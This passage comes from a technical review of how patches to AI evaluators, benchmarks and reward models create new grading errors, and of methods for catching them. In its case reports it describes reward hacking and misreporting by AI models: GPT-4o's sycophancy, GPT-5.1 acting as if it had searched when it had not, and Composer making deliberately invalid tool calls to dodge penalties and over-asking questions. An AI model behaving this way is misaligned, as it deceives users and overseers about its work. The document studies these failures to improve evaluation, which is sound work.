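Researchers scored the same outputs with the old and new evaluators, which showed that AlpacaEval's length correction caused the truncation error and worsened the constant-answer failure, and that the extended MBPP tests caused new false negatives. Most of Rajan's model-written tests would also have caused new false negatives, but they never reached a public benchmark. The forged libraries in SWE-Bench Pro are a plausible fourth public case, but the evidence is weaker.

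Five of the nine revisions in the table improved the benchmark without introducing any known grading errors: RewardBench 2, HumanEval+, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro V2 and Terminal-Bench 2.1. HumanEval+ is the least certain of these because of what happened with MBPP. The count may also be too high, since maintainers usually look hardest for the kind of error they set out to fix. But AlpacaEval's correction, which is not among the five, was probably still an improvement.

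| Revision | Problem addressed | What researchers re-measured | Next failure found | Relation to the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval to length-controlled version | Preference for long answers | Agreement with Arena, sensitivity to length, truncation | Truncated answers gain; constant answer scores highly | Caused; enlarged |
| Chatbot Arena to style control | Preference for length and formatting | Model rankings | None established | Unclear |
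| RewardBench to RewardBench 2 | Scores near the ceiling, reused prompts | Best-of-n selection and training results | Weak link to training results | Unrelated, already present |
| HumanEval to HumanEval+ | Wrong programs pass | Pass rates | Possibly over-strict tests | Not established |
| MBPP to extended tests | Wrong programs pass | Newly rejected programs | Correct programs fail | Caused |
| SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified | Unfair or unclear tasks | Task quality, contamination, wrong solutions | Over-strict and weak tests; contamination | Unrelated |
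| SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro | Contamination, flawed tests | Task quality | About 30% of tasks broken | Same source of tests, new tasks |
| SWE-Bench Pro to V2 | Flawed tasks, leaked solutions | Reference and empty solutions, model scores, attacks | Forged libraries; weak tests | Probably unmasked, then fixed; probably already present |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1 | Faulty tests, outdated software, tight limits | Scores and rankings of 19 agents | Some wrong solutions still pass | Unrelated, already present |

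## Case reports from deployed systems

The evaluators that companies use to train and monitor their products are mostly private. Outsiders usually can't rerun old versions, as they can with a public benchmark, so they learn about failures mainly from what the companies publish. A case report can establish that a failure can happen in a particular way and that the checks in use at the time missed it. It can't show how common such failures are, because companies have little reason to write about changes that went smoothly. Case reports also rarely include a control run, so they usually can't show what would have happened without the change.

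In the best-known case, a 2025 update caused OpenAI's GPT-4o to flatter its users. OpenAI had changed the reward to improve it in general, not to fix one known error. Other reports describe repairs to an evaluator, and the best-documented side effect of those repairs is that old and new scores were no longer comparable.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff had concluded that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

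OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term user feedback. Within days, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how memory was used and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

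OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 0.5 points from a flattering answer and the ratings signal adds 1.5. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the ratings signal has the rest, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.3 points. If the primary signal has 70%, flattery raises the score by 0.1 points. The primary signal penalises flattery equally in both cases, so testing it alone would not reveal the change.

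This causal explanation comes from OpenAI, which calls it an early assessment. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the update may have increased an existing tendency. The versions OpenAI had tested separately could have served as controls. If only the version with the ratings signal had become more sycophantic, that would have pointed to the ratings rather than memory or the newer data. Neither account gives such a comparison.

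### Why the checks missed it

Before release, the offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the release checks did not test for it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. The company released the new version because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

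The user trial was not fully independent of the new reward signal. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, and the reward signal came from the same kind of rating. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in the trial. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' policies passed their reference judge because the judge used in training had learned from it.

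Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that behavioural problems, including deception and personality, could now block a release even when the numerical results were good. It planned an optional early test phase for users and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI also said it would revise how the reward used feedback, to favour long-term satisfaction.

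The measurements of sycophancy in reward models described earlier show that a sycophancy test is feasible, but it only guards against a repeat of the same failure. A later method from OpenAI doesn't require anyone to name the failure in advance. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an existing model, have the new model write the next reply, and search the replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour. Applied in retrospect, the method would have caught calculator hacking, a habit in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

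The method was much worse at predicting how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real product. Calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour they could test the search on, so it is uncertain whether the search can find others.

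### A style reward that spread goblins

OpenAI traced another unwanted habit to a specific grader, and gave better evidence for this than it had for GPT-4o. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in their metaphors. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and when staff checked its verbal habits, they found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch.

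The cause became clearer after GPT-5.4, when the words became even more common. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Responses from this personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

Staff then examined the rewards used in training by comparing answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the score, the expected figure would be about 50%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words, since answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answer would have isolated it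 better.

Even so, the audit is better evidence than the rise in goblins after a launch. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one OpenAI model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation, but such changes can also distort a before-and-after comparison of product data.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward favoured some answers containing creature words, the model produced more of them, and its outputs then became training examples for later models. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

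OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. The company then gave Codex, its coding agent, an instruction not to mention them.

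The Nerdy reward case complicates before-and-after comparisons. If an old evaluator has already shaped the training data, its errors can appear in a model that developers release after fixing the evaluator, and a team that looked only at the dates might blame the new evaluator. The case does not show a repair creating a new fault, because the Nerdy reward was not a patch for a known error.

### Two repairs to a coding model's reward

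In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two faults that do resemble the patches in this reference. Composer is a coding model made by the company Cursor, which turns real users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version as often as every five hours.

The first fault involved tool calls, which are the model's requests to read a file or run a command. The developers discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a negative reward. For example, suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point, and the model has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt scores −0.4 points on average, so an invalid call, which scores zero, is the better choice. The developers fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

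The second fault involved the part of the reward that depended on edits to the user's code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward stopped the model from asking more and more of them. The developers noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward again.

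In both cases the model avoided a penalty by giving the evaluator nothing to penalise. Jackson and colleagues don't link the two faults or say whether the excessive questions began before or after the first repair. The faults may have been independent, or the first repair may have led to the second fault, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked one misleading pattern and their policy moved to another. A record of how often Composer asked questions before and after the first repair would help to settle this.

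Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the feedback comes from real users, who notice if the work isn't done. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly, but less convincing for conversation, since users' ratings probably contributed to the problem in the GPT-4o case. In user trials, Composer 1.5 improved on several measures, including a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages, but these results reflect the whole training method, not the two repairs alone.

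### Perspective's changing toxicity scores

Perspective is a free service that estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, which it defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Websites use it to help moderate comments, and researchers have used it to compare the toxicity of language models. Sap and colleagues (2019) and Welbl and colleagues (2021) reported that such scorers gave higher toxicity scores to text associated with minority communities.

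Perspective's developers frequently retrained it to correct weaknesses and biases. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the accumulated effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. The collection's creators had scored it by September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023.

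| Measure | Published scores | 2023 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts classed as toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed in the opposite direction. The words "black", "white" and "sex" were prominent in the prompts that Perspective stopped classing as toxic, as expected from a correction for identity terms. The largest drops in toxicity score were clearly corrections. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, went from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" went from 0.78 to 0.02. The largest increases in score were mostly for strong swear words that the old version had missed, often in unusual spellings or compounds.

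These extreme cases suggest that Perspective improved in both directions, but they don't show whether the update also created new errors among the thousands of smaller changes. Pozzobon and colleagues did not collect human labels for the prompts, so their data can't show how many of the 10,000 were old false positives and how many are new false negatives.

The damage to published comparisons is much clearer. HELM, a public benchmark, scored each language model's outputs when it added the model and kept that score, so models added at different times were scored by different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, less than six months after HELM became public. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, where first place is the least toxic.

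The same thing happened in research on making models less toxic. A 2022 paper on a method called UDDIA compared it with older methods using scores copied from an earlier paper. Rescoring lowered UDDIA's measured toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%, but UDDIA compared less favorably with the older methods than it had originally. Part of its published advantage probably came from being scored by a more lenient version of Perspective than the older methods were.

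Rescoring only some of the text causes a further error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If they score a model's outputs with the new version of the evaluator but keep the old prompt labels, the "toxic" group includes many prompts that the new version would score as non-toxic. Outputs that follow those prompts tend to be milder, so the model appears less toxic than it would if the same version had scored both prompts and outputs.

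An update can therefore improve every individual score and still make a ranking less accurate, if the ranking mixes scores from the old and new versions. Comparing each version of Perspective against human labels would show only the improvement. Researchers also had little chance to avoid this error, because Perspective's maintainers had said that they could not announce every update, and users could not call earlier versions.

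### Version changes in hosted language models

Judges that run on hosted language models are open to the same kind of unannounced change. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite a 2025 incident in which bugs, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests, degraded Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to the interface developers use. Announced updates can also change behaviour. They cite an earlier study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without modification fell from 52% to 10% between its March and June 2023 versions.

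One test ran 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, with three to five runs of each prompt. Functions for database queries and authentication mostly stayed stable across models. Output varied more on tasks that required JSON, a standard format for structured data. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. For one prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 filled in the data, but several other models returned empty JSON.

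Chishti and colleagues tested code-writing models rather than judges, but developers often ask a judge to return its verdict in JSON. A similar change could make some verdicts unreadable. If the software discards those verdicts, and they come disproportionately from difficult cases, the average score would shift even though the judge rated each case the same way as before.

The researchers describe the study as limited in scale and manual. They generated the responses by hand through Claude's web interface and checked formatting by inspection. Most of the differences were between models with different names, and a developer would normally choose between those deliberately. The one apparent silent change was a database function from Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. This could have been ordinary randomness, because identical prompts sometimes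 passed in one run and failed in another.

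## Comparing the old and new evaluator on the same cases

After patching an evaluator, a team can run the old and new versions on the same labelled cases and check every verdict that changed. Comparing overall accuracy shows only the net effect of the patch, but checking individual verdicts also shows which cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The comparison can only reveal errors that occur in the chosen cases, and it is weak evidence of how the new version will judge outputs that a model has optimised against it.

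### The basic comparison

The team first freezes both versions of the evaluator. For a language-model judge, this means saving the prompt, the exact model version, the sampling settings and the code that reads the verdict, because changing any of these can change the results.

The next step is to run the old version twice. As *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes, a language model can give different outputs for identical prompts even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Suppose the second run changes 40 verdicts in 1,000, half of them from right to wrong. A patch that did nothing would then appear to cause about 20 new errors.

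Retraining alone can change many of an evaluator's verdicts, so the control for a retrained evaluator is a second one retrained without the new data, as in the earlier experiment on bias training. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but on 10.4% of the test images exactly one classifier was right.

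The team then runs the new judge on the same cases and sorts them by which judge was right. In this made-up example, the old judge gets 850 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 880.

| | New judge right | New judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge right | 790 | 60 | 850 |
| Old judge wrong | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The patch corrected 90 verdicts (positive flips) and spoiled 60 (negative flips). McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. It uses only the 150 cases that flipped, because the others don't favour either judge. If the judges were equally accurate overall, a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other. With a small correction for using whole-number counts, the test statistic is

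(|90 − 60| − 1)² / (90 + 60) = 841/150 ≈ 5.6

Chance would produce a value this large only about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02), so the patch passes at the usual 5% threshold. Random flips tend to cancel out, so they rarely create a false improvement, but they make a real one harder to detect. The test assumes that the cases are independent, but ten answers to the same prompt are not independent.

### How a total can conceal a loss

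Suppose the patch was meant to stop the judge from favouring long answers, and that the user had asked for a detailed answer in 100 of the cases.

| Cases | Old judge right | Flips to right | Flips to wrong | New judge right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asked for detail | 85 of 100 | 5 | 35 | 55 of 100 |
| All others | 765 of 900 | 85 | 25 | 825 of 900 |
| Total | 850 of 1,000 | 90 | 60 | 880 of 1,000 |

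Accuracy on requests for detail falls from 85% to 55%. Overall accuracy still rises because the net loss of 30 cases there is smaller than the net gain of 60 elsewhere. McNemar's test on all the cases together can't detect the problem, since it uses only the total numbers of positive and negative flips, 90 and 60. It would give the same result if the negative flips were spread evenly over all types of case.

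The total also depends on how common each type of case is. Requests for detail make up 10% of this collection. If they made up more than about 18% of cases in actual use, the new judge would be less accurate overall than the old one.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives a real example, although it tested prompts for applications, not judges. The table shows how many of 30 answers per task passed every check when a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, used three prompts.

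| Task | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answering from documents, with citations | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total of 90 | 50 | 48 | 65 |

Adding generic rules barely changed the total, but at least 17 document answers went from passing to failing. The full prompt raised the total by 15, though at least 10 document answers still went from passing to failing.

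Breaking results down by type risks false alarms. If a team tests 20 independent groups at the 5% threshold and nothing has changed, the chance that at least one group looks significant is up to 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. The result for requests for detail easily meets that threshold, with a test statistic of 841/40, or about 21 (p ≈ 0.000005).

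The correction makes smaller losses harder to confirm. With 20 groups, an exact version of the test needs at least ten flips in a group, all from right to wrong, to detect a problem. A group of 50 cases could therefore lose 18 percentage points of accuracy undetected. A team can reduce this problem by naming a few important groups in advance. If someone notices a suspicious group while reading through the flips, the team needs fresh cases of that type to confirm the suspicion.

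Collection size matters for the same reason. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run after every change. If the collection in the example were a fifth of its size, it would have 200 cases, including 20 requests for detail. Of those 20, one would flip to right and seven to wrong. The exact test gives p ≈ 0.07, so a 30-point loss would not be significant even without a correction for multiple tests. A small collection can catch gross errors during development, but a release needs a larger one.

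### Inspecting the negative flips

*ELODI* (2022), a study of image classifiers, reports that negative flips typically include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence, so they are not all borderline cases. Someone should therefore read the flips, or a random sample if there are too many.

Some of the cases that flip from right to wrong will turn out to have wrong labels, and the new judge is right. Others will be cases that the old judge got right for a bad reason, such as the better answer being longer. Rerunning both versions a few times on each flipped case helps separate random changes from lasting ones. If the patch makes the judge answer twice with the order swapped, a flip may also be a tie rather than a preference for the worse answer.

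Reviewers should not see either judge's verdict before they decide. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a language model's answer first tended to agree with it, even when it was clearly wrong. Reviewers should also check some positive flips and some unchanged cases, because if they correct labels only among the negative flips, every correction favours the new judge.

For a verifier, it helps to count newly accepted wrong answers separately from newly rejected right ones, because a policy in training can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

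### What the collection should hold

A good collection contains past failures, ordinary cases, minimal pairs and fresh cases.

Testing on past failures shows whether earlier repairs still work, but it can make a new patch look better than it is. Suppose a judge answers some cases at random, with even odds of being right, and the team adds a case to the collection whenever the judge gets it wrong. The same judge will get about half of these cases right on the next run, so a useless patch will seem to have fixed half of the failures. Running the old version again on the same cases shows how many of the apparent repairs are due to chance.

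Ordinary cases should be a random sample of the cases the evaluator is used on. Without them, the overall results reflect only the difficult cases the team chose. Ordinary cases are also where new failures that nobody predicted are most likely to appear.

The probes described earlier are minimal pairs, two versions of a case that differ in one property, such as padding. The better answer should have that property in some pairs and the worse answer in others, to catch a reversed bias. These pairs can reveal losses that the original cases do not. For example, a patched judge might still get every original case right but fail on more of them than the old judge once someone pads the worse answer. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats this loss of robustness as a form of regression separate from lost accuracy.

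Fresh cases are ones that nobody used to design the patch. Dietz and colleagues recommend regularly collecting new human labels and including outputs from recent systems, because an evaluator that ranks old systems correctly may misjudge newer ones.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) suggests separate test suites for separate risks, such as factual errors, privacy leaks and adversarial prompts. This also groups the cases before anyone sees the results.

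### How repeated use wears out a collection

Suppose a developer tries 20 prompt edits on the same 1,000 cases. None of them makes the judge better, but each flips about 100 verdicts roughly at random. The measured change in accuracy then has a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the best of the 20 will appear to gain almost two points. If the developer keeps that edit and tries 20 more, the false gains add up. The edits have overfitted the collection, meaning that they raise measured accuracy on these 1,000 cases without making the judge more accurate on others.

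Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with random data. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, which were reserved for checking results. Each case had 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on new data. They built a classifier from 500 features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. It was over 63% accurate on the holdout set but only 50% accurate on new data. The holdout result was too high because the researchers had already used that set to choose the features.

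The simplest protection is to reserve a set of cases that developers don't look at until they have chosen a patch. The first result on this set is unbiased. If the team reads the errors and revises the patch in response, those cases belong in the development set and the team needs new reserved cases.

A reserved set lasts longer if developers learn less from it each time they use it. If they learn only whether each of ten patches passed or failed, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of results. Suppose the set has a one-in-a-million chance of misrepresenting any patch chosen without looking at the set. Then the chance that it misrepresents the eleventh patch, chosen in response to the earlier results, is at most 1,024 in a million. If developers get no more results after the first failure, only 11 sequences are possible and the bound drops to 11 in a million. Dwork and colleagues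 prove a general version of this argument.

Their other method, Thresholdout, compares a result on the development cases with the same result on the reserved set. If the two are close, it returns only the development figure. If they differ, it returns the reserved figure with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment with random data.

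By the theorem's constants, however, the formal guarantee would require more than five million reserved cases to answer 100 questions to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, even if no patch ever overfitted. The researchers did not intend these constants for direct use, and their own experiment used much looser settings. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), a later paper, points out that the method can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses, a limit that grows with the square of the reserved set's size. It recommends forming hypotheses on one set and confirming them on another.

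For public benchmarks, Dietz and colleagues suggest that a trusted body keep a subset hidden. They warn that hiding the labels doesn't help if a language model can predict them, and suggest testing whether one can.

### Reducing negative flips, and the cost

Researchers who study model updates have developed measures and remedies for negative flips, mostly for ordinary classifiers. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases. In the worked example, the rate is 6% overall and 35% for requests for detail. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. In the same example, the score is 790/850, or 0.93, overall and 50/85, or 0.59, for requests for detail.

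New errors can do disproportionate harm because people have already learned when to trust the model. In an online game, Bansal and colleagues had workers decide whether to accept an AI's advice, which was right 80% of the time, or work out the answer themselves at a cost. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, and accepting bad advice lost 16. Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. When the update introduced new kinds of error, the workers did worse than with the original AI because they trusted it where it now failed. Similarly, a team that sends human reviewers only the cases its judge is known to handle badly could miss new errors in other cases after a patch.

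Updated models often fail many cases that the old model got right. When Bansal and colleagues retrained classifiers on 5,000 examples instead of 200, performance improved on all three prediction tasks, but compatibility scores were between 0.40 and 0.76. They then added a penalty to the training objective for errors on examples that the old model had got right. A moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of performance, but achieving high compatibility noticeably reduced performance.

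Yan and colleagues tested several methods by training the same image classifier twice. The old model's error rate was 30.24%, except in the last row, where each version was an ensemble that averaged the outputs of 16 models.

| Method for training the new model | Error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on cases the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
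| Imitating the old model on all cases | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation trains the new model to imitate the old one, with six times as much weight on cases the old one got right. It removed almost two-thirds of the negative flips, with a small increase in error. Ensembles did better, but they need about 16 times as many parameters. *ELODI* aims to get the same benefit with only the compute needed to run a single model.

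The two teams disagree about which penalty works. Bansal and colleagues got the best results by giving extra weight to cases the old model got right, and found imitating the old model less effective. The results may differ because their old models had learned from only 200 examples and had unreliable confidence scores, so there was less worth imitating.

Focal distillation also reduces accuracy more when an update brings a large improvement. In one test, the new model had a better architecture and had trained on twice as many image classes. Focal distillation cut the negative flip rate from 3.56% to 2.44%, preventing about one new error per hundred images, but raised the overall error rate from 23.81% to 27.90%.

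If the old judge was often right because it favoured long answers, training the new judge to reproduce those correct verdicts could preserve the bias that the patch should remove. It is safer to write several candidate patches and, among those that fix the target error, choose one with few negative flips. The team can then check it on the reserved set.

### When a judge changes without notice

The comparison so far assumes that the team knows when its evaluator changed. If a hosted judge changes without notice, a team using it to monitor a product will not know whether a change in scores came from the product or the judge.

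*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the product's output with a fixed set of 200 human-scored "anchor" cases. In the main configuration, a cheap judge scores every new item from the product and a stronger judge scores about 30% of them. After every five items, the stronger judge also rescores one randomly chosen anchor. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between judge and human scores means the judge has changed.

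Checking for a shift after every new score creates many chances for a false alarm. Li limits this risk with imaginary bets. For each of five scoring criteria, one bet is that the judge has become more lenient and another is that it has become harsher. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, which is multiplied by some factor every time an anchor is rescored. If the judge hasn't changed, that factor averages 1, and the chance that a given stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The monitor raises an alarm when any of the ten stakes reaches 100, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%.

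A second set of bets tests for a fall in the product's scores. If it triggers an alarm first, the monitor waits for a set number of items before attributing the fall to the product, in case the anchors show that the judge has changed.

Li tested this on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers, and TL;DR, a set of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change to the judge after item 300. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which made scoring slightly more lenient. The other kept the model but gave it a stricter prompt.

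| Test | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New model detected, 200 anchors | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| New model detected, 50 anchors rescored a quarter as often | 4 of 60 runs | 4 of 60 runs |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge, 300-item wait | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| False alarms about the judge when nothing changed | 2 of 60 runs | 2 of 60 runs |

A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test on a rolling window of recent scores, gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams.

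The monitor detects small changes slowly, and it typically took about 500 items to detect the new model. The main configuration cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score everything, and the 300-item wait raised this to about 70% on HelpSteer2.

The attribution results need careful interpretation. In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also got worse. Li counts "judge" as the right answer in those runs because a changed judge can't give reliable evidence about the product, so a team that gets this verdict still has to check the product. With the more lenient model, the monitor had little chance to attribute the change to the product by mistake, because its product alarm responds only to falling scores.

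The anchors also track average scores, which can stay the same while individual verdicts change. On HelpSteer2, the new model's average correctness score was only 0.008 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two models gave identical scores on only 70% of items. Some of that disagreement may be random, and a second run of the old model would measure how much. Because the monitor combines anchors from all topics, it is also poor at detecting a change confined to one topic, such as the loss on requests for detail in the worked example. After an alarm, a team could compare verdicts case by case on the same 200 anchors, but so few cases would reveal only large losses.

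### Re-tuning a judge as its cases change

A judge can also become less accurate without changing, because the cases it scores have changed. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this "judge drift" and tested whether repeatedly rewriting the judge's prompt can keep it accurate. Li's anchors, by contrast, detect changes in the judge itself.

The judge rated conversations between customers and shopping chatbots from 1 to 5 for problems such as bias, and the researchers compared its ratings with human ratings. Each run had 500 conversation turns. An automatic method could revise the judge's prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using human ratings of earlier turns. The researchers screened 13 combinations of methods with two judge models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4. They then tested six configurations per model on streams where the mix of ratings changed abruptly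 after turn 214.

The next table shows three configurations on one type of stream. Each figure is the median reduction in error compared with the original prompt on the same turns, so a negative figure means the rewritten prompt did worse.

| Judge and method | Turns 164–214, before the change | Turns 215–265, after it | Turns 266–417, after another rewrite | Turns 418–500, after the last rewrite |
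|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, new scoring rubrics | 55.2% | −77.7% | −106.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, new instructions and examples | 56.7% | 13.7% | 23.5% | 19.3% |
| Gemma 4, added rules and examples | 53.4% | 28.9% | 47.2% | 52.4% |

After the change, the rubric method's error rose to more than twice the original prompt's. Kleinkop and colleagues say this is consistent with a prompt that had become too specialised to the earlier turns, but their experiments do not establish the cause. The rewrite after turn 265 did not help, probably in part because the method chose among its new rubrics by testing them on turns 96 to 163, all from before the change. The other two configurations chose their prompts in much the same way but had lower error than the original prompt throughout, so the choice of method also affects the result.

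Re-tuning was still worthwhile overall, since by the last interval all twelve configurations typically beat the original prompt. Reacting faster also helped on another type of stream, where the rubric method's median error fell from 0.53 to 0.47 points when it rewrote the prompt as soon as the average error over 20 turns reached 0.4. These results assume that a correct human rating is available immediately for every turn, which few deployed systems have.

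Kleinkop and colleagues did not report how re-tuning affected cases that the judge had previously handled correctly. Their methods tested candidate prompts on some earlier turns to choose among them, but the published errors cover only the turns that arrived while each prompt was in use, so there is no count of negative flips. They warn that revisions can damage such cases, but the paper they cite for this, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, did not test judges. The closest evidence in their own results is the rubric method's failure after turn 214, where the original prompt was much more accurate on the same turns. Running each final prompt on the first 214 turns would supply the missing count and would take 214 judge calls per run.

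## Testing under optimisation and searching for unlisted failures

To learn how a patched evaluator will behave when it selects answers or supplies a reward, a team has to optimise against the old and new versions and compare the outputs. Comparing the two versions on a fixed set of cases can't show this.

Lamparth and colleagues cite two studies in which a reward model's accuracy on fixed cases only loosely predicted the quality of the policy optimised against it. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise, then optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of its policy was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Ivison and colleagues trained policies with four reward models. The one with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the worst policy, and one that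 scored 73.6 produced the best. However, the policies differed by only 1.2 points, and each came from a single run.

### Optimising against both versions

Best-of-n selection is the test that needs the fewest resources. The model that the team plans to train or deploy writes, say, 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts. Both evaluators score the same answers, and the team takes each evaluator's highest-scoring answer to each prompt. An independent reference, which may be a person, a stronger judge or an answer key, then grades the selected answers with no label showing which evaluator selected them.

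The reference is needed only for the answers that the two evaluators pick. With 512 prompts, that is at most 1,024 of the 32,768 answers, and every prompt on which the evaluators agree can be skipped.

Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the model already writes. If a kind of answer appears once in 10,000 samples, it will turn up in fewer than 1% of pools of 64, whereas reinforcement learning can find it over many steps and make it common. Always taking the top answer also optimises differently from training with a KL penalty. Soft best-of-n, which picks each answer in the pool with probability proportional to exp(score/β), imitates that training more closely. Lamparth and colleagues note that it converges to the ideal trained policy as the pool grows.

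An evaluator that will supply rewards therefore needs a trial training run as well. The runs with the old and new versions should use the same starting model, prompts, settings and number of steps. They also need to last long enough for failures to appear, since Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier would have looked fine in a 100-step trial.

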